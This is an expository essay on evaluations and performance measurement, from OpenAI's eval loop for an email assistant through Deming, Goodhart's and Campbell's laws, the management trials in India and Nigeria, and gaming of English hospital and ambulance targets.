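# Evaluation as a tool for continuous improvement, and its limits

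## Improvement through measurement: the method, its origins and its known failures

An evaluation, or eval, is a repeatable test that scores how well a system, a person or an organisation does a defined task. Managers, engineers and governments use evaluations in an improvement loop, in which they specify what good work means, measure against that specification, change something and measure again. Factory engineers developed the practice in the 1920s, and hospitals, schools, ministries and software companies later adopted it. People can rarely measure the goal of the work directly (an educated pupil, a customer who got what she came for), so they measure a proxy, a quantity that normally moves with the goal. The method's best-known weakness is that a proxy that tracked the goal well while nobody paid it much attention may stop doing so when pay, budgets or reputations start to depend on it.

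### The loop, with an email assistant as the example

OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) is a primer for managers whose AI systems have disappointed them. It describes a loop of three steps, specify, measure and improve, and illustrates them with an AI sales assistant whose purpose is stated in one sentence: "Convert qualified inbound emails into scheduled demos while staying on brand."

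To specify, a small team of sales experts and engineers traces the path of an email from arrival to booked demonstration and marks every point at which the assistant must make a decision. These decisions include whether the sender is a possible customer or a student with a homework question, and whether the reply should quote a price. For each point, the team writes down what success looks like and what to avoid. The experts then decide on the right output for dozens of example emails. The emails and their approved outputs form the golden set, which serves as the reference for scoring. OpenAI advises against leaving this work to engineers alone, since they cannot judge what best serves a sales department's customers.

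Nobody can foresee every failure, so OpenAI recommends building a rough version early and reading 50 to 100 of its outputs. Error analysis means sorting the failures by type and counting each type. Suppose that, of 80 replies, eleven offer a demonstration to someone who was looking for a job, six quote last year's price and two are curt. The team can use these counts to decide what to fix first. It can also make the specification more precise, because few people would have thought to write a rule about job applicants before seeing the mistake.

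The team measures the assistant in a test environment that resembles real conditions, with real emails where possible and some rare cases where a mistake would be serious. Because expert reading is slow, the team can pass some of the scoring to an LLM judge, a language model that scores another system's outputs (OpenAI calls it an "LLM grader"). The sales expert still audits the judge's verdicts regularly and reads the assistant's logs directly, and measurement continues after launch. In the improvement step, the team rewrites prompts, changes which data the assistant can see, or revises the eval. It logs inputs, outputs and outcomes, sends doubtful or expensive cases to the experts, and uses their verdicts in the next round.

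OpenAI qualifies this advice by noting that definitive procedures for company-specific evals "have yet to emerge" and that some qualities are "difficult or impossible to measure". A scoring rubric can lead a team to focus on superficial features of a reply at the expense of the overall aim. The eval also needs constant upkeep, because new kinds of failure appear as models, data and business goals change. For products that outside customers use, OpenAI wants companies to keep running A/B tests, in which they give different groups of users different versions and compare the results.

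The primer is based on OpenAI's experience and gives no figures on how companies performed with or without the loop. OpenAI also sells the models that readers would be evaluating. The procedure uses the same expert verdicts in the eval and to improve the prompts or models, and OpenAI does not mention a held-out test, which a team keeps separate from the material used for improvement to check whether gains are real. An assistant tuned on the golden set may therefore do well on those emails without improving on new ones.

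### Shewhart, Deming and ordinary variation

The evaluation loop is much older than the performance indicators that companies already use, which OpenAI presents evals as naturally extending. Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Western Electric, which made equipment for the American telephone system, drew the first control chart in 1924. In his 1939 book, *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control*, he described specification, production and inspection as a circle, and likened them to stating a hypothesis, running an experiment and testing the hypothesis. The statistician W. Edwards Deming, who helped edit the book and taught Shewhart's methods to Japanese engineers and managers from 1950, gave the circle its familiar form, plan-do-study-act. Someone plans a change and predicts its effect, tries it (preferably on a small scale), compares the result with the prediction, and then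 adopts the change, drops it or repeats the cycle. Deming disliked the variant "plan-do-check-act" because "check" suggested inspection, whereas he meant learning.

Shewhart's problem was that no two telephone parts come out identical. Much of the variation comes from slight differences in material, temperature and handling that are always present and add up differently each time. Deming called these common causes. A worn tool or a bad batch of metal is a special cause, which an engineer can find and remove. The control chart helps to tell the two kinds apart. An inspector measures small samples at regular intervals, plots the results in order, and draws a line at the average with a limit on either side, usually three standard deviations away (the standard deviation measures typical scatter). A point beyond the limits is a reason to look for a special cause, but a single point within them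 is not.

The email assistant has the same problem. Suppose it handles 80 per cent of emails properly and the team scores 50 fresh ones every week. An average week brings 40 good replies, but chance alone will vary the count between about 32 and 48. A drop from 43 to 37 is no evidence that anything has changed. An improvement is just as hard to detect, because a new prompt that lifts the true rate to 85 per cent raises the expected count by only two and a half. Running both prompts on the same emails removes part of the variation, and larger samples reduce it further.

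People who react to ordinary variation as if something had changed can make matters worse. Deming demonstrated this by aiming a funnel at a point on a table, repeatedly dropping a marble through it and noting where the marble came to rest. When he moved the funnel after every drop to make up for the last miss, the resting points were more widely spread than when he left it alone.

Deming built his teaching on statistical measurement, yet in *Out of the Crisis* (1986) he told managers to abolish work quotas, numerical goals and management by objectives. He argued that a stable process already yields what its equipment, materials and training allow, and that setting a goal changes none of these. He estimated from experience that about 94 per cent of troubles belonged to the system, which only management can change. In his red bead exercise, volunteers used a paddle with 50 holes to draw beads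 from a box in which one in five was red, representing a defect. A foreman praised those who drew few red beads, scolded those who drew many and set goals for the next round, but the counts went up and down regardless. Deming thought that workers managed this way would protect themselves by distorting the figures or the work, and that those who could exceed a quota would stop when they reached it. He also believed that some important things cannot be measured, and in *The New Economics* (1993) he called it a costly myth that one cannot manage what one cannot measure.

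How widely the argument applies depends on what causes poor results. If people already do all that the system permits, a target can only change the reported figures. If they are holding effort back, a target might get them to work harder, and the question is then what other behavior it encourages.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The most cited warning about targets came out of British monetary policy. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank of England, where he worked as an economist, asked him to find out whether the demand for money was predictable. His estimates, published in 1970, pointed to a fairly stable relationship both for narrow money (chiefly cash and current accounts) and for £M3, a broad measure that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3 as its main gauge of monetary conditions. It also concluded that, if the relationship was stable,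 interest rates could control money growth without direct limits on bank lending. Those limits, which had existed more or less continuously since 1939, were lifted in 1971.

Within two years bank lending and £M3 were growing far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the formula had broken down. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart puts much of the blame on the reform itself. It encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering much better interest rates, until some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing their loans straight back in a bank. Narrow money kept its old relationship throughout. Goodhart was intrigued that similar formulas failed in most developed countries in those years, and that they almost always failed worst for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

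Goodhart stated his law as a joke, in a footnote to a paper for a conference in Sydney, *Problems of monetary management* (Goodhart, 1975). "Goodhart's Law" held that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a central-banking blog reproduces unsigned, he says he meant it as a throwaway line, with only limited observation behind it. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's worked-out argument that people change their behaviour when the policy that governs them changes. He adds that authorities that have set a target want to show success and may look away when they notice someone manipulating the figure, a point that later users of the law tend to leave out. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns regularities that are real but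 depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

A second example soon followed in Britain. The government that took office in 1979 made a target for £M3 the centrepiece of its financial strategy, despite warnings from the Bank of England. In a single month of 1980, £M3 rose by nearly 5 per cent, more than double the Bank's forecast, and it kept growing fast in the following years. Incomes did not surge with it, and inflation, which the target was meant to reduce, fell at about the rate the government had wanted.

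The American psychologist Donald Campbell developed his own law by studying social programmes, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) suggests that it arguably came first. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) wrote that the more people rely on a numerical indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but he gave specific examples. Some American police departments were judged on their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved, and officers failed to record complaints or put off recording them until they had solved the case. Burglars caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of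 which they had probably not committed. In Texarkana, private contractors whose fees depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test. Soviet nail factories made the largest nails when their target was total weight and the smallest when it was the number of nails.

Campbell's law covers damage both to a statistic and to the process it is meant to describe. Leaving a complaint unrecorded distorts the crime statistics without changing the amount of crime, but giving burglars reduced sentences for false confessions corrupts the justice process. Campbell trusted Chicago's census figures more than its voting figures, although the vote had far more safeguards, because votes had long decided jobs and money, while the census had until recently decided very little. As remedies, he proposed outside evaluators, one of whom had uncovered the Texarkana affair, and the use of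 several imperfect indicators at once, though he noted that another author doubted this would help.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) credits her with a shorter, more general restatement of the law, following earlier work by Keith Hoskin. In *'Improving ratings'*, an article on the auditing of British universities, Strathern (1997) discussed the spread of procedures for rating performance and observed that audit "does more than monitor" and takes on a life of its own.

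The three statements make different claims. Goodhart's concerns a statistical relationship that fails when people try to use it for control. This can happen without cheating; banks that competed for deposits after 1971 were doing what the reform encouraged. Campbell's concerns people and institutions under pressure. It treats distortion as a matter of degree and covers harm to the work as well as to the number. Strathern's is the broadest and most absolute. Read literally, it rules out a target that distorts a little and still does some good. Campbell's wording allows that possibility, which anyone judging an actual target has to consider.

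### Four ways in which a proxy fails

None of these sayings explains the mechanism. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, though they acknowledge that their categories do not match what the original authors meant. Basketball can illustrate them, with a scout using height as a proxy for skill.

Regressional failure can occur without anyone changing their behaviour. Selecting for a proxy selects for the goal and also for whatever separates the two. *New paper* (2018), a summary by MIRI, the research institute where Garrabrant worked, gives an example from basketball, where height helps but the best player is only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. For the same reason, the winner among twenty candidate prompts for the email assistant owes part of its lead to luck and will tend to do worse on new emails. Manheim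 and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the list, objects that this is not Goodhart's law. The objection is fair against the 1975 wording, which describes a relationship that collapses, because selecting players by height does not change the relationship between height and skill. But anyone who picks the top scorer and expects the score to hold will still tend to be disappointed.

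In the extremal case, the proxy reaches values so unusual that its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. A rule learned from people of ordinary height did not apply to him. Overoptimisation, pushing a proxy so far that the goal behind it stops improving or gets worse, often takes this form.

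Causal failure happens when somebody acts on the proxy and the action either does not advance the goal or changes the relationship between proxy and goal. A boy who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up the sport to grow has reversed cause and effect. The failure can also happen without a misunderstanding. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who chooses a site for windmills using correct wind speed data, then builds so many that they slow the wind.

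The adversarial variety requires a second party with its own aims. Aspiring professionals who know that scouts look at height may lie about theirs. Incentives make this worse because they give people a reason to care about the proxy but not the goal. Gresham College's *The Perverse and the Reverse* describes a financial company that gave its helpline staff a target number of minutes per query and tied bonuses to it. The staff soon hit the target fairly accurately, but that did not mean they had solved the callers' problems. Raising a score in ways that do not serve the goal behind it is called gaming.

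Several of these failures can occur together, but they call for different responses. A scout can discount a high score for luck and check whether the old relationship still holds among very tall players. Neither precaution helps much against a candidate who lies about his height, so the scout needs to measure him independently.

### Learning, comparison, and reward or penalty

The pressure on a measure depends largely on how people use it. The email team can use its score of 40 good replies out of 50 to learn. It reads the ten failures, fixes what it can, and gains nothing by inflating the score. It can rewrite the eval whenever it finds a better definition of a good reply, and a rough score is enough because the team learns from the failures.

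The company might instead use the figure to choose between two suppliers' assistants or to see whether this year's assistant is better than last year's. The test then has to stay the same for every assistant and from year to year, so being free to revise it becomes a drawback. Ordinary variation matters far more, and so does keeping the golden set secret, because a supplier that has seen it can prepare for it.

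A further step is to attach a target to the measure, a value that people or systems are rewarded for reaching or penalised for missing. If the supplier earns a fee for every demonstration booked, it has a reason to let the assistant book them with students and job applicants, much as the Texarkana contractors had a reason to teach the test. Campbell thought achievement tests might well be valuable indicators as long as teachers taught normally, but that payment by score ruined them. He also urged evaluators to judge policies and programmes and to refuse to judge individuals, partly on moral grounds and partly, he confessed, from cowardice, because people whose careers are at stake can sabotage an evaluation and will try to.

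Officials often blur these uses. In Social Science Space's *How Do We Improve the Process of Government Improvement?* (2015), Kathryn Newcomer, a scholar of public administration, reviewed some sixty years of American federal performance schemes, most of which were eventually discarded. She urged agencies to give managers reasons to ask for evaluation to learn, not only to account for themselves. This is difficult because people find new uses for a successful measure. Researchers were studying £M3 in 1970, the Bank of England then made it its preferred gauge, and by 1980 a government had staked its credibility on it.

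## Textile mills in India and civil servants in Nigeria: does measured management raise performance?

In 2008 a team of economists that included Nicholas Bloom of Stanford hired an international consultancy to introduce something close to Deming's loop at cotton-weaving plants near Mumbai. They chose at random which firms would get the full programme. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reported large gains in quality and productivity. The random choice makes the result valuable because successful firms may find it easier to adopt good management, and it is hard to tell from a survey whether the success or the good management came first.

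### The trial near Mumbai

Seventeen family-owned firms with 28 plants between them took part. The average firm had about 270 employees and annual sales of $7.5 million, which put it among the largest one per cent of Indian manufacturers. Oil stains, broken threads and wrong colours were so common that 19 per cent of the factory workforce checked and mended cloth, according to *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials.

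Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) report in *Do Management Interventions Last?* that 93 per cent of the treatment plants recorded defects before the trial. But only 29 per cent monitored them daily or by type, and none had a standard system for analysing the records and acting on them.

The consultants worked from a list of 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories. Plants were to record every defect by type, log when and why machines stopped, and keep daily accounts of yarn entering and leaving the store. Managers were to review defects and efficiency with their staff every day and draw up plans to reduce the most common problems. The list also included routine maintenance, a clear factory floor, procedures posted on the wall and a few rewards for good performance.

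The experiment itself covered 20 plants. Consultants spent about 15 days over one month diagnosing each plant, then gave it a detailed report on its performance with recommendations for change. The 14 treatment plants then received four months of help in carrying out the recommendations, again at about 15 consulting days a month, while the six control plants received none. Afterwards both groups received a day and a half of light advice each month in return for their data. The trial therefore compared advice and practical help with advice alone, so it may understate the effect of the whole package on a plant that had received neither.

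By August 2010 the treatment plants had adopted, on average, a further 38 per cent of the listed practices and the control plants a further 12 per cent. Defects fell by an estimated 43 per cent according to the 2013 article, or "roughly 50 percent" according to J-PAL. Looms stood idle less often, and output rose by 9.4 per cent relative to the control plants. The treatment plants also held less stock and needed less labour for mending, so total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) rose by about 17 per cent in the first year. The economists estimated from these changes that profits rose by about $325,000 per plant per year, roughly doubling.

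With so few plants, these figures are imprecise. The Inter-American Development Bank's database entry on the trial lists the productivity effect as 0.15 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.08. Two standard errors either side of the estimate give a range from roughly no change to a rise of about 36 per cent. The trial also cannot show how much of the gain came from measurement, since the plants began cleaning their floors and servicing their looms at the same time. But nearly all of them had already been recording defects for years without much benefit, so any contribution from measurement came once somebody sorted the records, read them and acted on them.

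### Which practices survived

The received wisdom at one leading consultancy was that improvements of this kind last about three years. The economists stopped observing the plants in 2011 and returned in 2017. Treatment plants had used 25 per cent of the 38 practices before the trial and 60 per cent by its end, and in 2017 they used 46 per cent. Control plants had risen from 28 to 40 per cent, then fallen to 32 per cent by 2017. Executives in the treated firms had also copied many practices to plants that the consultants had never advised, and those plants used 47 per cent in 2017.

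All the treatment plants improved between 2008 and 2011, but those still operating in 2017 had all slipped since then. The gap between treatment and control plants had lasted, although nobody had found the self-sustaining cycle of improvement that admirers of Toyota describe.

Many plants went on collecting figures on defects after they had stopped using them as the consultants intended. Across the whole study, all 20 plants that had started to record defects by type continued to do so. But seven of the 14 that had adopted an analysis and action plan based on those records abandoned it, and seven of the 13 that had introduced daily meetings about defects stopped holding them. By contrast, 12 of the 13 plants that had begun to monitor the causes of machine stoppages every day were still doing so.

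Bloom and colleagues presume that managers found the daily quality work costly and not very valuable. That judgement may have been reasonable if defects had become rare enough for a weekly check to suffice, but the follow-up did not measure defects. According to the firms, the arrival of a new plant manager led to well over half of the dropped practices in the original treatment plants, and directors across all plants often let practices lapse when other business took up their time.

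The evidence that performance gains lasted is less direct than the evidence from the trial itself. The economists had no budget to extract detailed production records again, so they counted looms and employees. By 2017 the treated firms ran 51 per cent more looms per employee relative to the control firms. They used the usual relationship between looms and output in the local industry to infer that output per worker was about 35 per cent higher. This inference holds only if that relationship, which came from a survey six years earlier, was the same in the treated firms in 2017.

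### Public projects in Nigeria

In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger (2018) studied a similar question in government. They examined some 4,700 public projects for which the Nigerian civil service was responsible. Independent engineers had assessed how much of each project was complete, so the organisations doing the work were not assessing themselves. The researchers coded these assessments by hand.

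To measure management, the researchers adapted a survey that Bloom and John Van Reenen had developed for factories, in which interviewers ask managers about their practices and score the answers. They interviewed senior officials at 63 organisations and used the scores to build separate indices for autonomy and for incentives and monitoring. The autonomy index reflects how much officials can contribute to policy and its execution, and how flexibly they can respond to a project's peculiarities. The incentives and monitoring index reflects whether the organisation collects performance indicators, how it reviews them, and whether it rewards staff for results. Several organisations often carried out the same type of project, such as drilling boreholes, so the researchers could to some extent compare similar projects across organisations.

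In the working paper that preceded the article, Rasul and Rogger (2013) found that completion rates were 18 per cent higher in organisations that scored one standard deviation higher on autonomy, and 14 per cent lower in those that scored one standard deviation higher on incentives and monitoring. They suggest that officials with more autonomy are better able to finish a plan because they can adapt it to local circumstances. They suggest that incentives and monitoring went with lower rates because officials have many duties and rewards were poorly targeted. Superiors' subjective judgements may also have encouraged officials to seek favour.

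The Indian figures come from an experiment, but the Nigerian ones are correlations, because nobody assigned monitoring to organisations at random. Ministers may watch an organisation more closely because its projects are failing, in which case poor completion causes monitoring. They may also give freedom to officials who have already shown that they can deliver. Comparing similar projects removes differences between boreholes and roads, but not differences in the competence or honesty of the organisations that build them. The data cover thousands of projects, but the management scores vary across only a few dozen organisations.

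### A worker with two tasks

The explanation based on workers' many duties comes from a well-known economic model. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why some employers pay fixed wages "even when good, objective output measures are available" and workers respond strongly to incentives. In most earlier models, the worker had a single task, so a better measure justified a stronger reward. When a job has two tasks, rewarding one also changes how much effort the worker puts into the other.

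Suppose that a government engineer divides her effort between inspecting building sites, which head office counts, and solving the problems she finds there, which it does not see. Call the amounts *m* (measured) and *u* (unmeasured). She takes some professional satisfaction in both, worth 6 to her per unit, and head office may add a bonus *b* for each unit of inspection. Effort becomes more tiring the more of it she makes, and effort on one task makes the other more tiring too. Her net benefit is

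(6 + *b*)*m* + 6*u* − ½*m*² − ½*u*² − ½*mu*.

She increases each kind of effort until the burden of one more unit equals its reward, so *m* + ½*u* = 6 + *b* and *u* + ½*m* = 6. The bonus appears only in the first condition, but it raises *m*, and a higher *m* lowers *u*. If a project needs both inspection and problem-solving, the product of the two can represent its value to the public.

| Bonus per unit of inspection | Inspection (*m*) | Problem-solving (*u*) | Value to the public (*m* × *u*) |
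|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

At the highest bonus, head office sees inspections triple while the value of the work disappears, even though the engineer has neither lied nor broken a rule. The small bonus does some good because the extra effort it draws out outweighs the slight imbalance between her two tasks. How large a bonus can be without doing harm depends especially on how strongly the tasks compete for her energy.

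Holmström and Milgrom consider the extreme case of a worker who cares only about her total effort, not how she divides it between tasks. Any bonus, however small, then moves all her effort to the measured task. If the other task is essential, a fixed wage works best, as long as she will do some work without a bonus. Their full model also includes chance errors in measurement and a worker who dislikes uncertain pay, both of which further weaken the case for bonuses. Another remedy is to divide the jobs, so that one person does the easily measured work for a bonus and another does the rest for a fixed wage.

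Work on one task can also make another easier. If the last term in the formula had a plus sign, inspection would make problem-solving easier, and a bonus of 3 would raise inspection from 12 to 16 and problem-solving from 12 to 14. Before applying the model to a workplace, one has to know whether measured and unmeasured work hinder each other.

### Does the model explain the contrast?

The theory that people neglect unmeasured work fits the Indian case well, though mainly because it predicts that little should go wrong there. In the weaving plants, quality and quantity supported each other, since cloth without defects needs no mending and a well-maintained loom both runs longer and weaves better. The plants also measured defects, output, stock and stoppages together, so managers could neglect fewer important things without being noticed. The consultants changed rewards very little. Among the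 treated firms' plants, the share that rewarded ordinary workers for performance went from 60 per cent to 70 and then back to 60, while the share that recorded defects by type went from 25 per cent to 85 and then 95. The trial is therefore good evidence for using measurement to find and fix faults, but it provides little evidence on paying people by the results.

The Nigerian case is harder to explain with the model, which predicts that workers will do more of whatever their superiors reward. If Nigerian organisations had rewarded completion, they would probably have finished more projects, though perhaps badly built ones. If incentives lowered completion, the organisations must have rewarded something else, such as punctual reports or spending money on schedule, at the expense of completion. That is plausible in a bureaucracy, but the completion figures alone do not establish it.

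Other explanations would produce the same correlation without any such shift of effort:

- The indicators may have been inaccurate, so that superiors rewarded the wrong people and corrected the wrong projects.
- Collecting and reviewing figures takes time that officials could have spent on the projects, even if no reward is involved.
- Rewards that depend on a superior's opinion may encourage officials to please the superior.
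- Failing organisations may attract monitoring, as described above.

"Monitoring" also refers to rather different things in the two studies. In Mumbai, a supervisor sorted the previous day's faults by type and discussed them with people who could fix a loom that morning. In Nigeria, monitoring was a score on an index that combined the collection of indicators with rewards for meeting them. The index therefore cannot show whether monitoring for learning, without rewards, would also have been associated with fewer completions.

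Rasul and Rogger repeated their study in Ghana with Martin Williams, and presented it as a "scientific replication". In *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness* (2018), they coded progress reports on more than 3,600 projects and found the same pattern, a positive association for autonomy and a negative one for incentives and monitoring. In the version published in 2021, they added that the negative association was weaker for tasks that officials could define clearly in advance. This roughly fits the multitask model, because a clearly defined task leaves less of the work unmeasured. Finding the pattern in a second country makes it less likely that something peculiar to Nigeria caused it, but reverse causation could still explain the results in both countries.

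Factory experiments test the model's mechanism more directly. Hong, Hossain, List and Tanaka (2018), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, offered workers in Chinese factories a bonus for each piece they produced. Workers on a flat wage produced much more, but the quality of their work dropped sharply. Those already earning piece rates produced only slightly more, with no effect on quality. In these factories, rewarding output did harm unmeasured work, but the extent of the harm depended on how workers were already paid.

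A garment factory in Pakistan faced the same trade-off. It paid its sewing workers piece rates, which favour speed, and in September 2014 it added a visible check on quality. Supervisors placed a green, yellow or red card on each worker's machine, and a red card stopped production at that point until the worker had fixed the fault. Faran and Taylor (2025), in *The effect of a management intervention on firm performance and quality defects*, followed nine assembly lines before and after the change. Defects fell, but output and productivity generally fell too, most clearly on the lines making the simplest and the most complicated garments. Every line received the cards on the same day, leaving no comparison group, so other changes around that time could explain part of the result. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that Mumbai's gains in both quality and quantity will appear elsewhere.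 The Pakistani factory already had industrial engineers balancing its lines and screens showing output in real time, so it may have had less waste to remove.

*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) studied small rural schools in India where teachers were often absent. In randomly selected schools, teachers had a pupil photograph them at the start and end of each day with a tamper-proof camera, and their pay depended on the number of days they attended. Absence fell by 21 percentage points and pupils' test scores rose. The incentive was well designed because attendance was hard to falsify and rewarding it did not draw effort away from teaching, which is easier once a teacher has come to school.

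The closest thing to an experimental test of the Nigerian result comes from Punjab, Pakistan. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with about 600 officials who buy everyday supplies for public offices. The researchers randomly gave some officials more freedom from the government accountants who approve purchases, offered others performance pay, and gave a further group both. Freedom alone reduced prices by 9 per cent with no loss of quality, and helped most where the accountant tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay had little effect overall, though it helped where the accountant did not delay approvals. A bonus is little use to officials when someone else's delays affect the price, which is close to what Deming had told managers about quotas.

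## Hospital waiting times in England and school tests in the United States: targets with penalties

In the early 2000s the British government set maximum waiting times for English hospitals and put managers' jobs at risk if patients waited longer. In January 2002 the United States adopted No Child Left Behind, a law that imposed steadily harsher consequences on schools with poor test results. Reported results improved in both countries, but Campbell's law gives reason to doubt figures tied to penalties. Economists have therefore compared them with figures that carried no penalty, and found that part of the improvement was real.

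### Star ratings and the managers at risk

The National Health Service (NHS) is tax-funded and treats people free of charge, so patients have to queue for non-urgent hospital care. In the early 1990s some waited more than two years for admission. In 2000 the government announced that by March 2001 nobody in England should wait more than 18 months, and that the limit would then fall by three months a year until it reached six months in March 2005. The limit had fallen to 18 weeks by 2008, according to *You Don't Always Get What You Want* from the Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research organisation.

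From 2001 the government also gave each NHS trust, an organisation that runs hospitals or ambulance services, a published annual rating of zero to three stars. The rating used about 50 targets and indicators, but a few "key targets" counted most, and for hospitals these were mainly about waiting. Managers of three-star trusts gained more freedom from central control, while managers of trusts with no stars could lose their jobs. In the first year 12 hospital trusts received no stars. The health secretary called them the "dirty dozen", and six lost their chief executives, according to Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*. In 2004 the *Sun* newspaper named the chief executives of nine zero-rated hospitals across two pages. Nurses at one such hospital asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they were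 in uniform.

Bevan and Hamblin argue that public embarrassment caused most of the improvement. They cite an experiment by Judith Hibbard and colleagues with 24 hospitals in Wisconsin, in which one group had its safety record publicised, another received its record privately and a third received no report. Hospitals in the public group made significantly greater efforts to improve, although patients did not move from the worse hospitals to the better ones. In England, however, hospitals faced embarrassment and the threat of dismissal together, and Bevan and Hamblin concede that separating the two effects would take more research.

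*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) called the regime "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet industry. Soviet planners based next year's target on this year's output, so a sensible factory director beat the plan only slightly. The English waiting limits were less open to this problem because the government had fixed the timetable years ahead, so doing well did not make a hospital's next target harder.

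### England against Scotland

Waits might have fallen anyway, since the government was also giving the NHS more money. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) compared England with Scotland in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* The two countries had much the same health policy until 1999, when Scotland gained control of its own health service. Scotland kept a looser 12-month guarantee, did not publish each hospital's waits and did not dismiss managers for missing the guarantee.

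The economists calculated how much the share of long waits changed in England and subtracted the change in Scotland over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the share of people on the list who had waited over six months fell from 30 to 25 per cent in England and rose from 20 to 22 per cent in Scotland. The estimated effect would be a reduction of seven percentage points, five from the fall in England and two from the rise it avoided. The two countries can start from different levels, but the method assumes that they would have followed the same trend without the new policy. The economists found no significant difference between the two countries' trends before 1999, which supports that assumption but cannot prove it for later years.

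The official figures were a poor basis for such a comparison. Scotland left out patients who had postponed treatment and some whose cases it considered a low clinical priority. In December 2002 these patients made up 28 per cent of the people waiting. By its own count, Scotland had almost nobody waiting more than 12 months, but it would have missed its guarantee under English counting rules. England usually restarted the count of a patient's waiting time when the patient turned down an offer of admission. Propper and colleagues therefore made three estimates. Two used the official counts, with and without the patients whom Scotland excluded, and the third used hospital discharge records, which neither government used to judge hospitals.

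In all three, the share of people waiting over six months fell by six to nine percentage points more in England than in Scotland. Six points is about a fifth of the June 1997 level. The reduction was about 35 per cent of the starting level for waits of more than nine months, and about 60 per cent for waits of more than 12 months. The effects shrank when the economists allowed for differences in spending, staffing or population health, but remained statistically significant.

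The supporting evidence from discharge records matters most, because hospitals had little to gain by falsifying them. But the English decline looks less clear in those records than in the official counts, which is a reason for some caution. The study compares only two countries, so any other change that affected one of them after 2000 could explain part of the result. It also cannot separate the effects of the targets, the publication of results and the threat to managers, because all three were introduced together.

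Propper and colleagues valued the benefit at about £58 million a year, or 0.1 per cent of the NHS budget. This estimate counts about 580,000 fewer months spent waiting beyond six months, at about £100 a month, and excludes reductions in shorter waits, such as from five months to four. Any harm to care that the target did not cover would have to be subtracted. OHE (2016) reports that a follow-up study found no decline in quality as measured by death and readmission rates. Those two measures would miss many other harms, including loss of sight, which some patients did suffer.

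### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

Ambulance services provide a closer comparison, because the whole United Kingdom adopted the same target. It was to reach 75 per cent of category A calls, which might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. England and Wales both set 2001 as the deadline, but only England made the target part of its star ratings. English services met it on average from 2003. When the Welsh service missed it, the Welsh government lowered the target to 65 per cent and then to 60, and the service missed those too. Bevan and Hamblin report that Wales spent more per head on ambulances than rural English services did, so a lack of money does not explain the difference.

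Their figures also cover the calls that counted for less. The table gives the number of English services that met each standard, out of 32 in the first year and 31 afterwards. Category B calls were serious but not immediately life-threatening, and category C calls were not serious.

| Standard | Weight in the star rating | 2000–01 | 2002–03 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 17 | 26 |
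| 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 | 22 | 25 |
| 95% of category B and C calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Minor target until 2004 | 13 | 13 | 7 |
| 75% of category B and C calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Services improved where their rating depended on it and hardly anywhere else, much as the multitask model predicts. The government may have wanted some neglect of minor calls, since a heart attack should come before a sprained ankle. But the categories were unreliable. Each service decided for itself what counted as life-threatening, and the share of emergency calls in category A ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent across services. An urgent request from a family doctor did not count as category A, so it could wait behind a less serious call that did.

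The NHS inspectorate found that staff at one service had "corrected" response times of just over eight minutes to bring them below the limit. It then examined the data for all of England. Where nobody has altered the times, the number of calls falls unevenly as response times lengthen, with no jump at any particular minute. In about a third of services, the inspectors found an abrupt break at eight minutes. They fitted a line to the calls answered between seven and eight minutes and used it to predict how many should fall between eight and nine. Most of the suspect services had recorded significantly fewer calls than predicted.

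Bevan and Hood wrote in 2006 that nobody knew how far the reported improvements were real. Bevan and Hamblin later estimated that even the most blatant altering of recorded ambulance response times would have raised a service's result by at most 6 per cent, whereas performance had improved by up to 20 per cent since 1999. On this estimate, altered times did not account for most of the improvement at those services. The estimate does not cover other ways of making the figures look better, such as starting the clock late or reclassifying calls afterwards. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified calls, though the inspectors found firm evidence of it only once.

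Exposure alone did not stop the falsification. Inspectors had identified the Wiltshire service as one of the worst offenders, but its control room still changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

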